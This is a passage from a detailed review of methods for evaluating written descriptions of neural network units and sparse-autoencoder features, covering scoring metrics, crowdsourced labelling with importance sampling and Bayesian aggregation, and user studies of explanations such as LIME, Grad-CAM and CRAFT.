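1. Take a unit and a description that is correct or the best available. For a unit in the output layer, this is the name of the category it stands for. Write down a 1 for every input that fits the description and a 0 for every other input, then compute the score.
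2. For the missing labels test, change a random half of the 1s to 0s. This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cats" for a unit that fires on all cats. Compute the score again.
3. For the extra labels test, go back to the original list and change random 0s to 1s until there are twice as many 1s. This imitates a description that is too broad. Compute the score again.
4. Count the units whose score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score passes if it fell for over 90% of units in both tests.

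They ran the tests on eight sets of units from image and language models, and on simulated units that match a description perfectly. Five of the 18 scores passed. The table shows the results on real units for those five and for four that failed.

| Score | Fell when too narrow | Fell when too broad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
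| Correlation, top and random inputs only | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |

Recall never fell in the extra labels test, because adding 1s to the list cannot reduce the number of activating inputs that fit the description.

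Accuracy fails for a different reason, which is easiest to see in a simulated unit that fires on a share γ of all inputs. After the extra labels test, the description fits a share 2γ, and half of those inputs leave the unit silent. The scores become

recall = γ/γ = 1

IoU = γ/2γ = 1/2

accuracy = 1 − γ

If a unit fires on one input in 10,000, a description can be wrong about half the inputs it picks out and still be 99.99% accurate. Its IoU would be one half, however rarely the unit fires. This difference matters most for sparse-autoencoder features, which fire very rarely.

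Correlation detects overly broad descriptions on the full dataset, but not when half the inputs come from the top of the activation range and the rest are random, as in OpenAI's automated scoring. A small random sample contains few inputs that fit the broad description but don't activate the feature, so the score behaves much like recall.

Randomly changing a list of labels only crudely imitates a bad description, so Oikarinen, Yan and Weng repeated the tests with real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The same five scores passed, and recall again never fell when the category was broader.

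A score can pass and still be unreliable. Cosine similarity passes, but it can fail to pick out the right description after the same constant is added to all of a unit's activations, a change with no practical significance. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng recommend correlation instead. Correlation also did best in a separate test of whether correct descriptions score higher than incorrect ones, though that test mostly used output-layer units, which may differ from those deeper inside a network.

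### What ratings are still good for

Ratings take little work because people only look at the strongest examples. The scores that pass both tests also require checking whether the description fits all the other inputs, or at least a well-chosen sample of them.

Rating studies are also good at catching descriptions that are plainly wrong. One GPT-2 neuron in the prompt-tuning study fires on the word "to". The description "words related to financial markets and economic conditions" received an average rating of 1.4, while one that named the preposition averaged 4.8. If a description does not fit even the inputs that activate a unit most, there is little point in paying people to test it on thousands of others.

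A low rating can mean either that the description is poor or that the unit has no describable pattern. Bau and colleagues dealt with this by counting only units for which raters had already accepted a human-written phrase. Oikarinen and Weng used their two evaluators' ratings to set a cutoff on their program's measure of fit, and estimated that 20% to 30% of units have no simple description. Describing some of those units may take more than one word.

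Language models now do much of this screening. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a model marks whether each activating example matches the description and grades how specific the description is, to filter out poor features. The judge in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) compares two descriptions on a passage that strongly activates a neuron, with instructions not to penalise either for themes missing from that passage. The instruction suits neurons that respond to several things, since one passage may show only one of them. But it also lets a description list extra themes without penalty, which worsens the bias towards broad descriptions.

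Oikarinen, Yan and Weng suggest keeping the human ratings as a measure of recall and adding a separate measure of precision. A generative model would produce new inputs that fit the description, and the researchers would record how many activate the unit. For the dog unit, the model would turn the description "animals" into pictures of horses, cats and birds, none of which would activate the unit.

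## Labelling studies: turning a written description into predicted activations

A labelling study can reveal that a description is too broad or too narrow, because people judge inputs that barely activate the unit as well as the top examples. Ratings of top examples alone can't reveal that a description is too broad, and Oikarinen, Yan and Weng found that tests on newly generated inputs favour descriptions that are too narrow.

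*Beyond Top Activations* (2026), by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues at UC San Diego, is the most complete study of this kind. It tests written descriptions of units in image networks. Much of it is about making the labels affordable and dealing with workers' mistakes.

### The task and the score

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk see 15 photographs and an instruction such as "Select all the images that contain: ground beetle." The page includes a suggestion to do an image search if they don't know the term. They earn five cents for the task, which takes about 15 seconds, or roughly one second per photograph.

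The researchers then compute the correlation between the labels and the unit's activations:

ρ = (1/N) Σᵢ [(aᵢ − μₐ)/σₐ] · [(cᵢ − μ_c)/σ_c]

Here N is the number of photographs, aᵢ is the unit's activation on photograph i, and cᵢ is the label, which is 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't. The symbols μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. A photograph raises the score if its activation and label are both above average or both below average, and lowers it if one is above and the other below. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the description doesn't help predict the activation. The label is a crude prediction that activation will be high where the description fits and low everywhere else.

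Correlation passed both sanity checks described earlier, and it also separates the two descriptions of the "stop" feature. If we treat that feature as either on or off in each of the 1,000 passages, "the word stop" scores 0.47 and "stop after don't" scores 0.86.

### Choosing which photographs to label

The formula needs a label for every photograph, and the study used the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. At about $600 per description, evaluating a few thousand units would cost around $1 million.

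Labelling a random sample takes less work but fails when the concept is rare. Each ImageNet category has 50 photographs in the validation set. A random sample of 180 photographs contains 0.18 from a given category on average, and about 84% of such samples contain none. If no photograph in the sample fits the description, every label is 0, so σ_c is 0 and the correlation is undefined. If only one fits, the score depends almost entirely on that photograph.

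Oikarinen and colleagues instead use importance sampling, which means drawing the informative photographs more often and then giving them less weight:

1. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text much as CLIP does, estimates how likely the description is to fit each photograph.
2. A program standardises SigLIP's estimates and the unit's activations, as in the formula above, and multiplies them. The photographs with the largest products, positive or negative, should affect the correlation most.
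3. The program draws photographs mostly in proportion to the size of these products. One draw in five, on average, comes at random from the whole set.
4. Workers label the photographs drawn.
5. The program multiplies each photograph's contribution by p/q, where p is its chance of selection in a purely random draw and q is its actual chance.

The actual chance is

q(x) = 0.8 · q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 · p(x)

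A photograph that is 20 times as likely to be sampled as it would be at random therefore counts one twentieth as much. The random part keeps q from falling below 0.2p, so no photograph gets a weight above 5. Without it, SigLIP could give a photograph that fits the description almost no chance of being sampled, and that photograph would get an enormous weight if it were drawn.

Drawing in proportion to the products follows a standard result in statistics. Let h(x) be the contribution of photograph x. After the correction, each draw adds h(x)p(x)/q(x) to the estimate. If q(x) is proportional to |h(x)|p(x), this term has the same size on every draw, and the estimate varies as little as possible between samples. Choosing q this way would require knowing the true labels in advance, so SigLIP's guesses replace them.

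The correction in the last step distinguishes this procedure from OpenAI's, which mixes top and random inputs and so makes correlation behave much like recall.

Importance sampling reduced the number of photographs needed by a factor of about 13, but it helped most with concepts that SigLIP could already recognise well. The researchers simulated samples of 180 photographs, with no labelling mistakes, for 2,048 units. SigLIP could identify the concepts of about half the units almost perfectly, and for those the average error in the estimated correlation fell from 68% with random sampling to 9% with importance sampling. For about a tenth of the units, SigLIP did little better than chance at recognising the concept, and the error with importance sampling was still 27%.

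A version without SigLIP, which draws photographs by the square of their activation, also did much better than random sampling, though not as well as the version with SigLIP.

### Correcting for workers' mistakes

When a concept is rare, even a small error rate can mean that most of the photographs a worker marks don't fit the description. The first version of the study, from 2025, put the workers' error rate at 13%. Suppose a worker labels 10,000 photographs, of which 100 fit the description. At that error rate, the worker correctly marks about 87 of the 100 but also wrongly marks about 1,287 of the other 9,900, so only about 6% of the marked photographs fit.

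The usual remedy is to ask several workers and take a majority vote. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule instead, in a procedure they call Bayesian Rating Aggregation. It replaces the yes-or-no label with the probability that the description fits, given the votes:

P(fits | votes) = P(votes | fits) P(fits) / [P(votes | fits) P(fits) + P(votes | does not fit) P(does not fit)]

P(fits) is the prior, the probability before anyone votes. If every worker has the same error rate η and they make mistakes independently, the rule is easier to use in terms of odds:

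odds after voting = odds before voting × [(1 − η)/η]^(yes votes − no votes)

With an error rate of 13%, each "yes" multiplies the odds that a photograph shows the object by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same number. For a rare object with a prior probability of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99. Two "yes" votes raise them to about 45 to 99, a probability of 31%, so two people who agree that the object is there are still more likely to be wrong than right. A third "yes" raises the probability to 75%.

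The published version of the study puts the error rate at about 23%, which makes the problem considerably worse.

| Error rate | Correct marks out of 100 | Wrong marks out of 9,900 | Probability after two "yes" votes | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 87 | 1,287 | 31% | 75% |
| 23% | 77 | 2,277 | 10% | 27% |

In the main study, three workers judged each photograph, and the researchers set the prior in two ways. The first was a fixed 5% for every photograph. With an error rate of 23%, two "yes" votes and one "no" then give a probability of 15%, whereas a majority vote would count the photograph as a match. The second was SigLIP's estimate for that photograph. The same three votes give 77% if SigLIP's estimate is 50% and 0.3% if it is 0.1%, so the estimate can outweigh the workers' votes.

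To test the whole procedure, Oikarinen and colleagues had nine workers label each of 600 photographs for each of ten units, and compared the results with ImageNet's category labels. They report that Bayesian aggregation cut the number of ratings needed per photograph by a factor of about 3, and that the two techniques together cut the total cost by a factor of about 40. Testing a description with both techniques costs $2.16 for 180 photographs and three workers. The first version of the paper gave factors of 30 for the other technique, 5 for Bayesian aggregation and 150 for both, and copies with those figures still circulate.

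At that price, each description's score is only rough. On this test, the researchers expected their estimate of a description's correlation to be off by an average of about 20% with the SigLIP prior and 25% with the fixed prior. Averages over many units are more reliable.

The assumption of independent mistakes is also doubtful. Workers who misunderstand a vague description in the same way will agree with each other, so adding more votes won't correct the error. One of the language-model methods sometimes produced the description "Undetermined Selectivity", which nobody could apply to a photograph.

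The workers disagreed a great deal. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond what chance would produce, was 0.27 for one network in the main study and 0.19 for the other. When three of the authors and the workers labelled photographs for the same ten test units, kappa was 0.77 among the authors and 0.40 among the workers. Much of the noise therefore comes from who does the labelling and how carefully they do it, and a few attentive raters might be more useful than many hurried ones.

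### Which descriptions did best

The main study covered 100 units from a late layer of each of two networks, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer. It compared five methods of writing descriptions. Each method described all 200 units, which made 1,000 descriptions, and the comparison cost $2,160 in total.

CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Linear Explanations each produce a simple concept label. INVERT picks the concept that the unit's activation best separates from everything else. Linear Explanations, which Oikarinen and Weng (2024) introduced, predicts a unit's activation as a weighted sum of concepts:

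activation ≈ w₁ · P(concept 1 | image) + w₂ · P(concept 2 | image) + …

SigLIP estimates the probabilities, and a program looks for the few concepts and weights that best predict the activation on all the images. The crowd study allowed only one concept per unit to keep the comparison fair.

Oikarinen and Weng designed the method to cover a unit's whole activation range because the images that activate it most can be misleading. One ResNet-50 unit responds most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals, so someone who saw only its top images would miss the animals.

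The other two methods use language models. DnD is the caption-based method of Bai and colleagues. MAIA is an agent, built here on GPT-4o, that runs experiments on a unit to describe it. Using MAIA cost $65 for the 100 ResNet-50 units and $116 for the 100 vision transformer units.

The table gives the average correlation for each method, with SigLIP's estimates as the prior and with the fixed prior of 5%.

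| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ResNet-50, fixed prior | Vision transformer, SigLIP prior | Vision transformer, fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| DnD | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.056 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, and neither language-model method, DnD or MAIA, beat the best simple labels. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to the two methods' focus on strongly activating images and to the quality of their descriptions, which varies more from unit to unit. MAIA sometimes wrote the best description of any method, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" for one ResNet-50 unit, but it failed badly on other units.

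This result reflects the particular language models used as well as the methods. DnD ran on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and MAIA on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both far behind current models. A stronger model might write more consistent descriptions, but it would still miss the weaker activations if it were given only the top images.

All the correlations are low. Even with SigLIP, the best method averages about 0.21 over the two networks, so its labels account for less than 5% of the variation in activation. With the fixed prior, it averages about 0.11.

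Workers' mistakes account for some of this. If three workers each made mistakes 23% of the time, a perfect description of a unit that fires on 100 out of 10,000 photographs would score only 0.21 by majority vote and 0.35 with Bayesian aggregation and the fixed prior. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, since hardly anyone would confuse objects as different as a lorry and a ground beetle. But it means the scores in the table are better for comparing methods than for judging how good any of the descriptions are.

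The scores were also low when SigLIP did all the labelling, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Linear Explanations then averaged 0.24 on ResNet-50 and 0.30 on the vision transformer. Describing each ResNet-50 unit with several concepts, 4.7 on average, raised that model's score to 0.38. The units are also part of the problem. One in ResNet-50 responds to both trains and invertebrates, which no single concept covers. The vision transformer had several units with scores above 0.5, including one that seems to fire only on ibex and mountain goats.

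### How much the result depends on SigLIP

The researchers used SigLIP in almost every stage of the study. They scored eight methods with it in a preliminary round, from which they chose the five finalists. They also used it to help choose the photographs, to supply one of the priors, and to help write the winning descriptions.

The SigLIP prior is the most serious concern. Linear Explanations picks the concept for which SigLIP's estimates best match a unit's activations, and the prior then adds similar estimates to the labels used to score that concept. This should favour Linear Explanations even if the workers disagree with SigLIP about the photographs.

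The table partly supports this. Replacing the SigLIP prior with the fixed one leaves Linear Explanations in first place, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect on the vision transformer shrinks from 0.088 to 0.008. The lead over CLIP-Dissect is statistically significant on both networks with the SigLIP prior, but on neither with the fixed prior. Linear Explanations still beats the other three methods significantly with the fixed prior.

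The lower places also change. On ResNet-50, INVERT falls from second to fourth and CLIP-Dissect moves up to second, although only 0.004 separates second from fourth. In the first version, second place on ResNet-50 also changed, from CLIP-Dissect to DnD. On the vision transformer, MAIA falls from third to last. The workers' votes therefore support the claim that one kind of simple label beats the two language-model methods, but not the claim that simple labels generally do, since on ResNet-50 DnD does as well as CLIP-Dissect and slightly better than INVERT.

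Even with the fixed prior, SigLIP still influences which photographs the workers see. The weighting should keep this from raising or lowering scores on average, but the scores are less precise for descriptions that SigLIP can't recognise. Such descriptions may be more common among the long ones that language models write.

Another objection to the preliminary round is that, according to the crowd study's appendix, the same version of SigLIP was used to write Linear Explanations and to score the methods. Oikarinen and Weng had warned in 2024 that the model that writes an explanation should not also simulate the unit from it, because a misunderstanding common to both steps would go unnoticed. The researchers used a different version of SigLIP to choose photographs and supply the prior, but an unrelated model would have been a stronger safeguard. They got the same ranking with SigLIP's successor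 as the prior, but that model is also closely related to SigLIP.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also recommend testing descriptions on data that wasn't used to write them. In the crowd study, most methods produced their descriptions from the same validation photographs that the workers labelled. This probably does little harm when a method picks one concept from a list, since a single concept can't match many chance patterns in 50,000 photographs.

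Evidence from outside the crowd study is somewhat reassuring. The researchers matched descriptions from every method except MAIA to category names, to find ResNet-50 units that could recognise categories the network had never learned. Linear Explanations found the best units on all three datasets, though CLIP-Dissect nearly tied with it on the one made up of scenes. DnD came last on the other two.

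It is harder to tell how much the workers added. On the test with known ImageNet categories, human votes needed about 800 judgements per description to match the accuracy of SigLIP alone, and the main study collected 540. With 540 judgements, combining the votes with SigLIP's estimates was more accurate than using either alone. With more than about 1,000, the votes were most accurate without SigLIP. However, SigLIP is well suited to these categories and might be much less accurate on unusual descriptions.

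### What the workers were not asked

The instruction about ground beetles doesn't mention a network, so workers just judge whether a photograph contains a ground beetle, and the formula turns their answers into predictions about the unit. This keeps their guesses about neural networks out of the result, but it also means the study doesn't test how people use a description to predict a unit's response. Someone who knew that a unit responds to ground beetles might expect a stronger response to a close-up than to a beetle half hidden in leaves, or might expect some response to other beetles. Workers can't give graded answers like these, because they can only tick a photograph or leave it unticked.

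The study also has no baseline without explanations. Workers can't do this task without a description, and labels unrelated to the activation already have an average correlation of zero with it. A suitable control would pair each unit with the description of another unit in the same layer. In a layer where many units respond to animals, a description of the wrong animal might still score above zero. The difference between the scores for the right and wrong descriptions would show how much the right one helps a reader predict that particular unit.

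The workers' labels may also favour simple descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts could struggle with concepts that need specialist knowledge, and suggest recruiting experts for those. The task is also fast, and one second is hardly long enough to apply a description with several conditions, though it is enough to look for a dog. Mistakes lower the correlation, so an accurate but complicated description can score lower than a cruder one.

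Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect also rank above DnD and MAIA on both networks by SigLIP's own scores, which don't depend on the workers' haste. This is evidence against haste as the main cause of the result. It isn't conclusive, because SigLIP is an image–text model and may itself handle long or abstract phrases poorly.

### Labelling text

Nobody appears to have run an equivalent study on text features by having people label passages from across the activation range and correlating the labels with the activations. The researchers expect that language-model descriptions might do better on sparse-autoencoder features, because each feature is more likely to respond to only one thing, but nobody seems to have checked this with human labels.

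The annotation exercise in *C²R* comes closest. Annotators write a short explanation from passages with the activating words highlighted. They then read 15 texts and list the ones where they think the feature should activate at least once. This question is about the feature itself, an advantage over the photograph task. But the annotators wrote the explanations themselves and had seen the activating examples, so the results can't show whether an explanation would help someone who had only read it. The purpose was to compare people's scores with those of a language model, GPT-5-mini.

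Other studies use language models as labellers. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a model reads a text and a list of feature descriptions and marks which features are present. Even this was expensive, so the researchers had it label only 1,000 of their 5,000 texts.

In both cases, a low score may be partly due to the wording of the instructions. The model must count a feature as present if the text is merely "related to the feature's concept", and the *C²R* annotators must avoid reading their explanation too specifically. A labeller who followed either instruction might mark "bus stop" for the feature that fires only on "don't stop" and "won't stop", even if the description mentioned the negation.

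Rarity would be a greater obstacle than it was with photographs. Suppose a feature fires on one passage in 10,000 and the description is perfect. If workers make mistakes 13% of the time, a randomly chosen passage that gets three unanimous "yes" votes has only a 3% chance of fitting the description. It would take five unanimous "yes" votes to make a match more likely than not, or eight if the error rate is 23%.

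Importance sampling would help, with a language model replacing SigLIP. Researchers could draw passages by activation alone to avoid relying on that model, but they would rarely get passages such as "bus stop", where the description "the word stop" fits but the feature doesn't activate. They could search for the word to include such passages, as long as they knew each passage's chance of selection and corrected for it. For a description of a topic or a tone, a word search wouldn't be enough, and they would again need a model to find passages that might fit.

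## Predicting a whole model's output from explanations

Predicting a model's output is a harder test of an explanation than predicting when a unit fires, because the explanation has to convey more and people already predict outputs fairly well without it. With a perfect description of the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a reader knows that it will fire on "Don't stop the car here. What should the driver do?", but the description doesn't link the feature to any particular answer. The reader will probably predict the answer anyway, because anyone who understands the question can guess it.

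In the simplest kind of network, the output would depend on a weighted sum of activations:

score = b + w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on input x, wᵢ is how far that feature pushes the score up or down, and b is a constant. A description of the inputs that activate feature 1 helps a reader estimate f₁(x), but it leaves out w₁ and all the other terms, of which there can be many. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) trained an SAE with 6,144 features on a news classifier. Eight features are active on each token, so an article of 50 tokens produces 400 activations. Real networks also combine features in non-additive ways.

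Most people want to predict a model's output, since that is what they use the model for. A good description of a feature's inputs doesn't guarantee that they can. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* compares 90 SAEs on three language models and finds a fairly weak link between how interpretable the features are and how well they steer the model's output. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that researchers should focus less on what a feature represents and more on what happens when they manipulate it.

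In nearly all the experiments where people predict a model's output, the explanations cover individual decisions, and most of the models are classifiers with two possible outputs. These experiments are indirect evidence about feature descriptions, but they show how much an explanation can help and how easily a study can overstate the benefit.

### Before and after an explanation

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and later excluded three. One classifier judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive or negative. The other used personal data, such as that in a census table, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

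- LIME fits a simple linear model around one input and lists five words or facts, each with a weight for how far it pushed the prediction.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction almost always stays the same.
- Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the prediction flips.
- Prototype shows the most similar known case and what makes it similar. It is a separate network designed to classify this way, so it explains its own predictions.
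- Composite combines the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output on the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, its true label and the model's prediction, and predicted the model's output on an altered version of the input, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

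The text classifier was right about 81% of the time, so a student could match it that often on ordinary reviews just by judging each review correctly. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose inputs on which the model was wrong half the time. For the counterfactual test, they chose altered inputs so that half changed the prediction.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw explanations. The first two columns of figures combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

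| Explanation | Text | Personal data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped. But the study's 2,166 answers were divided among so many conditions that the margins of error are 8 to 13 points either way, so several of the other methods could have a useful effect that the study did not detect.

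On average, all five methods did better than no explanation in the counterfactual test, but three did worse in the forward test. One reason may be that students couldn't look back at the examples while predicting in the forward test, whereas they had the explanation in front of them in the counterfactual test. Some students in the forward test said they found it hard to remember what they had learned.

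One of the altered reviews shows how an explanation can help. In the original, the reviewer wrote that a film "pretty much sucks" but has a funny moment or two, and the model classified the review as positive. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights that, with the baseline, added up to 1.04, while "sucks" had a weight of only −0.23. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept the funny moment, so a student could work out that the prediction would probably stay positive. With LIME or Prototype explanations, five of six answers were right, compared with three of six before students saw them.

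Another review called a film "bittersweet", and Anchor gave that one word as the condition for the positive prediction. The altered version removed the word, and the prediction changed to negative. Anchor's rule covers only inputs that contain "bittersweet", so it couldn't help students predict this change. Across all types of explanation, only seven of the 13 answers students gave after seeing explanations were right. A feature description has the same limitation if it names something that is enough to activate the feature but omits other things that also do.

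Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. Composite was among the highest-rated methods on both kinds of data, though it produced no clear improvement. Prototype had the lowest average rating on personal data, yet it was the only method with a significant gain in the counterfactual test. Hase and Bansal compared ratings with accuracy answer by answer. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for personal data was almost the same. The ratings may have been slightly related to accuracy, but they could not replace measuring it.

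### Where the model looks and what it sees

Students in that study always made predictions without explanations before making them with explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by giving each participant only one kind of explanation, or none. The study recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and tested attribution maps, heat maps that show which parts of an image most influenced a classifier's decision.

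Participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted its output on seven new images without maps. They repeated this twice with further images and could look back at the examples they had studied. One group saw maps unrelated to the classifier, to control for the possibility that any map would make people pay closer attention.

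The researchers used three classifiers, each for a different pair of categories. The first had learned to distinguish huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. The third distinguished red foxes from kit foxes and made many mistakes, so the participants' task was to work out when it would fail.

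Colin and colleagues divide accuracy with an explanation by accuracy without one:

utility = accuracy with explanations ÷ accuracy without explanations

and combine the results from the three rounds. A utility of 1.34 means that people were right 34% more often than those who had seen no explanations. That is a smaller difference in percentage points than it sounds. If the baseline is 60%, it means an accuracy of about 80%.

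*CRAFT* (2022) applies the same test to explanations that are closer to SAE features. It takes the activations of one layer on many small crops from images of one category and approximates them as

A ≈ UWᵀ

where A holds the activations, W is a dictionary of concepts, and U records how strongly each crop contains each concept. All the entries of U and W are zero or positive. Like an SAE, it rewrites the network's internal state as a combination of learned features, though with a much smaller dictionary. The explanation of a concept is a set of crops that contain it strongly, with no written description.

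| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
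| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The maps helped most with huskies and wolves. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the outputs correctly, compared with 63% for those without maps. Three kinds of map significantly improved predictions on this task and three did on the leaves, but only SmoothGrad did on both, and none helped with the foxes.

Researchers usually judge attribution maps by an automated measure of faithfulness. They remove the pixels that a map marks as most important and check how quickly the classifier's score falls. A quick fall means the map has found pixels that matter to the classifier. Colin and colleagues found that this measure was a poor guide to which maps helped people, and that some of the least useful maps scored among the best. They also saw signs of a negative relationship. These results are a good reason not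 to assume that more faithful maps are better for people, but with only six methods and two tasks on which maps helped at all, they aren't firm evidence that such maps are worse.

The researchers had a better explanation for the failure on foxes. An attribution map shows which parts of an image affect the classifier's output, but not which features of those parts matter. A map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. With huskies and wolves, people only need to notice that the map highlights the snow. The researchers also found that the more similar the highlighted regions looked in the two categories, the less the maps helped.

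A description of a feature might help here because it says what the feature responds to, but the CRAFT results are mixed. On huskies and wolves, people shown concepts without maps did better than people shown any attribution map, and adding maps to the concepts raised accuracy in the last round to 95.5%. On leaves, CRAFT did about as well as the best maps. On foxes, people who saw its concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation. The baseline is Colin and colleagues' original participants, who were recruited separately, but that is unlikely to explain such a large improvement on huskies and wolves.

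CRAFT also measures how much each concept matters to the output. It varies the strength of the concepts at random and computes

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all concepts except i)] ÷ Var(Y)

where Y is the classifier's output. This is the share of the variation in output that would remain, on average, if every concept except i stayed fixed. A concept that the classifier ignores gets a score near zero. Descriptions of a feature's inputs contain no such information.

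Learned concepts can also be worse than a plain list of examples. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people which properties of an artificial animal mattered to a classifier. The researchers controlled the animal's leg position, colour, block shape and background, so they could change one property at a time and measure its effect. One group saw 50 images arranged by the classifier's output, with no other explanation. They did better than a second group, who saw concepts that a program had extracted from the network much as CRAFT does. A third group saw how each image would have to change to alter the output, and did about as well as the first.

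The concepts in that study were only weakly related to the output, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.34. The study also presented them as highlighted regions of example images, which are a poor way to show that the classifier depends on where the legs are relative to the body. Snow behind a wolf is much easier to show in a crop. The participants had to identify what mattered and did not predict outputs. Still, any study of feature descriptions should include the plain grid as a baseline, since people may learn more from seeing a model's inputs and outputs than from reading about its features.

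### Changing the output by editing the input

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave 173 people a more active task with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People classify these reviews with only about 60% accuracy, compared with nearly 90% for the models, so they have few useful intuitions to rely on.

In each training round, a participant guessed the model's prediction and then saw the answer, the model's confidence and, in some groups, an explanation. They had up to three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident or changed its prediction, and the display updated after each edit. They weren't allowed to change what the review said about the stay, so they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but couldn't add a made-up complaint about rude staff.

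A test round without explanations followed every two training rounds, so participants, unlike Hase and Bansal's students, didn't have to remember everything until the end. Each session lasted 90 minutes and included 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews.

One of the models was a logistic regression, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, so its weights are a complete and faithful explanation. People who saw these weights highlighted in the training reviews predicted its output correctly only 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who didn't. They did somewhat better at editing reviews in the test rounds, where they reduced the model's confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the others. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant, though in their main regression the margin of error just includes zero. The difference was much larger during training, when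 the weights were visible. Participants who saw them flipped 37% of the predictions, compared with 8% for the others.

The other model was BERT, Google's 2018 neural language model. Two of its explanations, LIME and integrated gradients, highlighted words according to their influence on each individual prediction. For the other two, the researchers trained a simple linear "student" model to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other reviews, and it matched BERT's predictions 88% of the time. One group saw the student's word weights highlighted in each review. Another also saw a list of the 20 words that pushed the student most towards "genuine" and the 20 that pushed it most towards "fake".

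The table shows the results for BERT. The editing results come only from the test rounds, when explanations were no longer shown, but the prediction accuracy covers the whole session.

| Explanation during training | Outputs predicted correctly | Predictions flipped by editing | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
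| Student's word weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Student's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's predictions. But the word lists more than doubled the share of the model's predictions that people could flip, a clearly significant improvement. The student's weights without the lists also seemed to help, though the effect narrowly missed the usual significance threshold in the main regression. LIME and integrated gradients did not help in the test rounds.

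The word lists may have helped with editing and not with prediction because editing requires less knowledge. In the weighted sum at the start of this section, someone who knows that one word has a large negative weight can lower the score by adding that word. To predict the output, they would need to know whether all the terms add up to more or less than zero. A description of one feature supplies at most one of those terms, so it may help people predict the effect of changing that feature even if it doesn't help them predict the output on a new input.

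Unlike the other explanations, the word lists also apply to every review, so participants could learn them once and use them later, and they show which way each word pushes the output. A feature description is general too, but it usually gives no direction. An editor who read "Fires on mentions of family members" wouldn't know whether to add a mention of a husband or remove one.

### When the model explains itself

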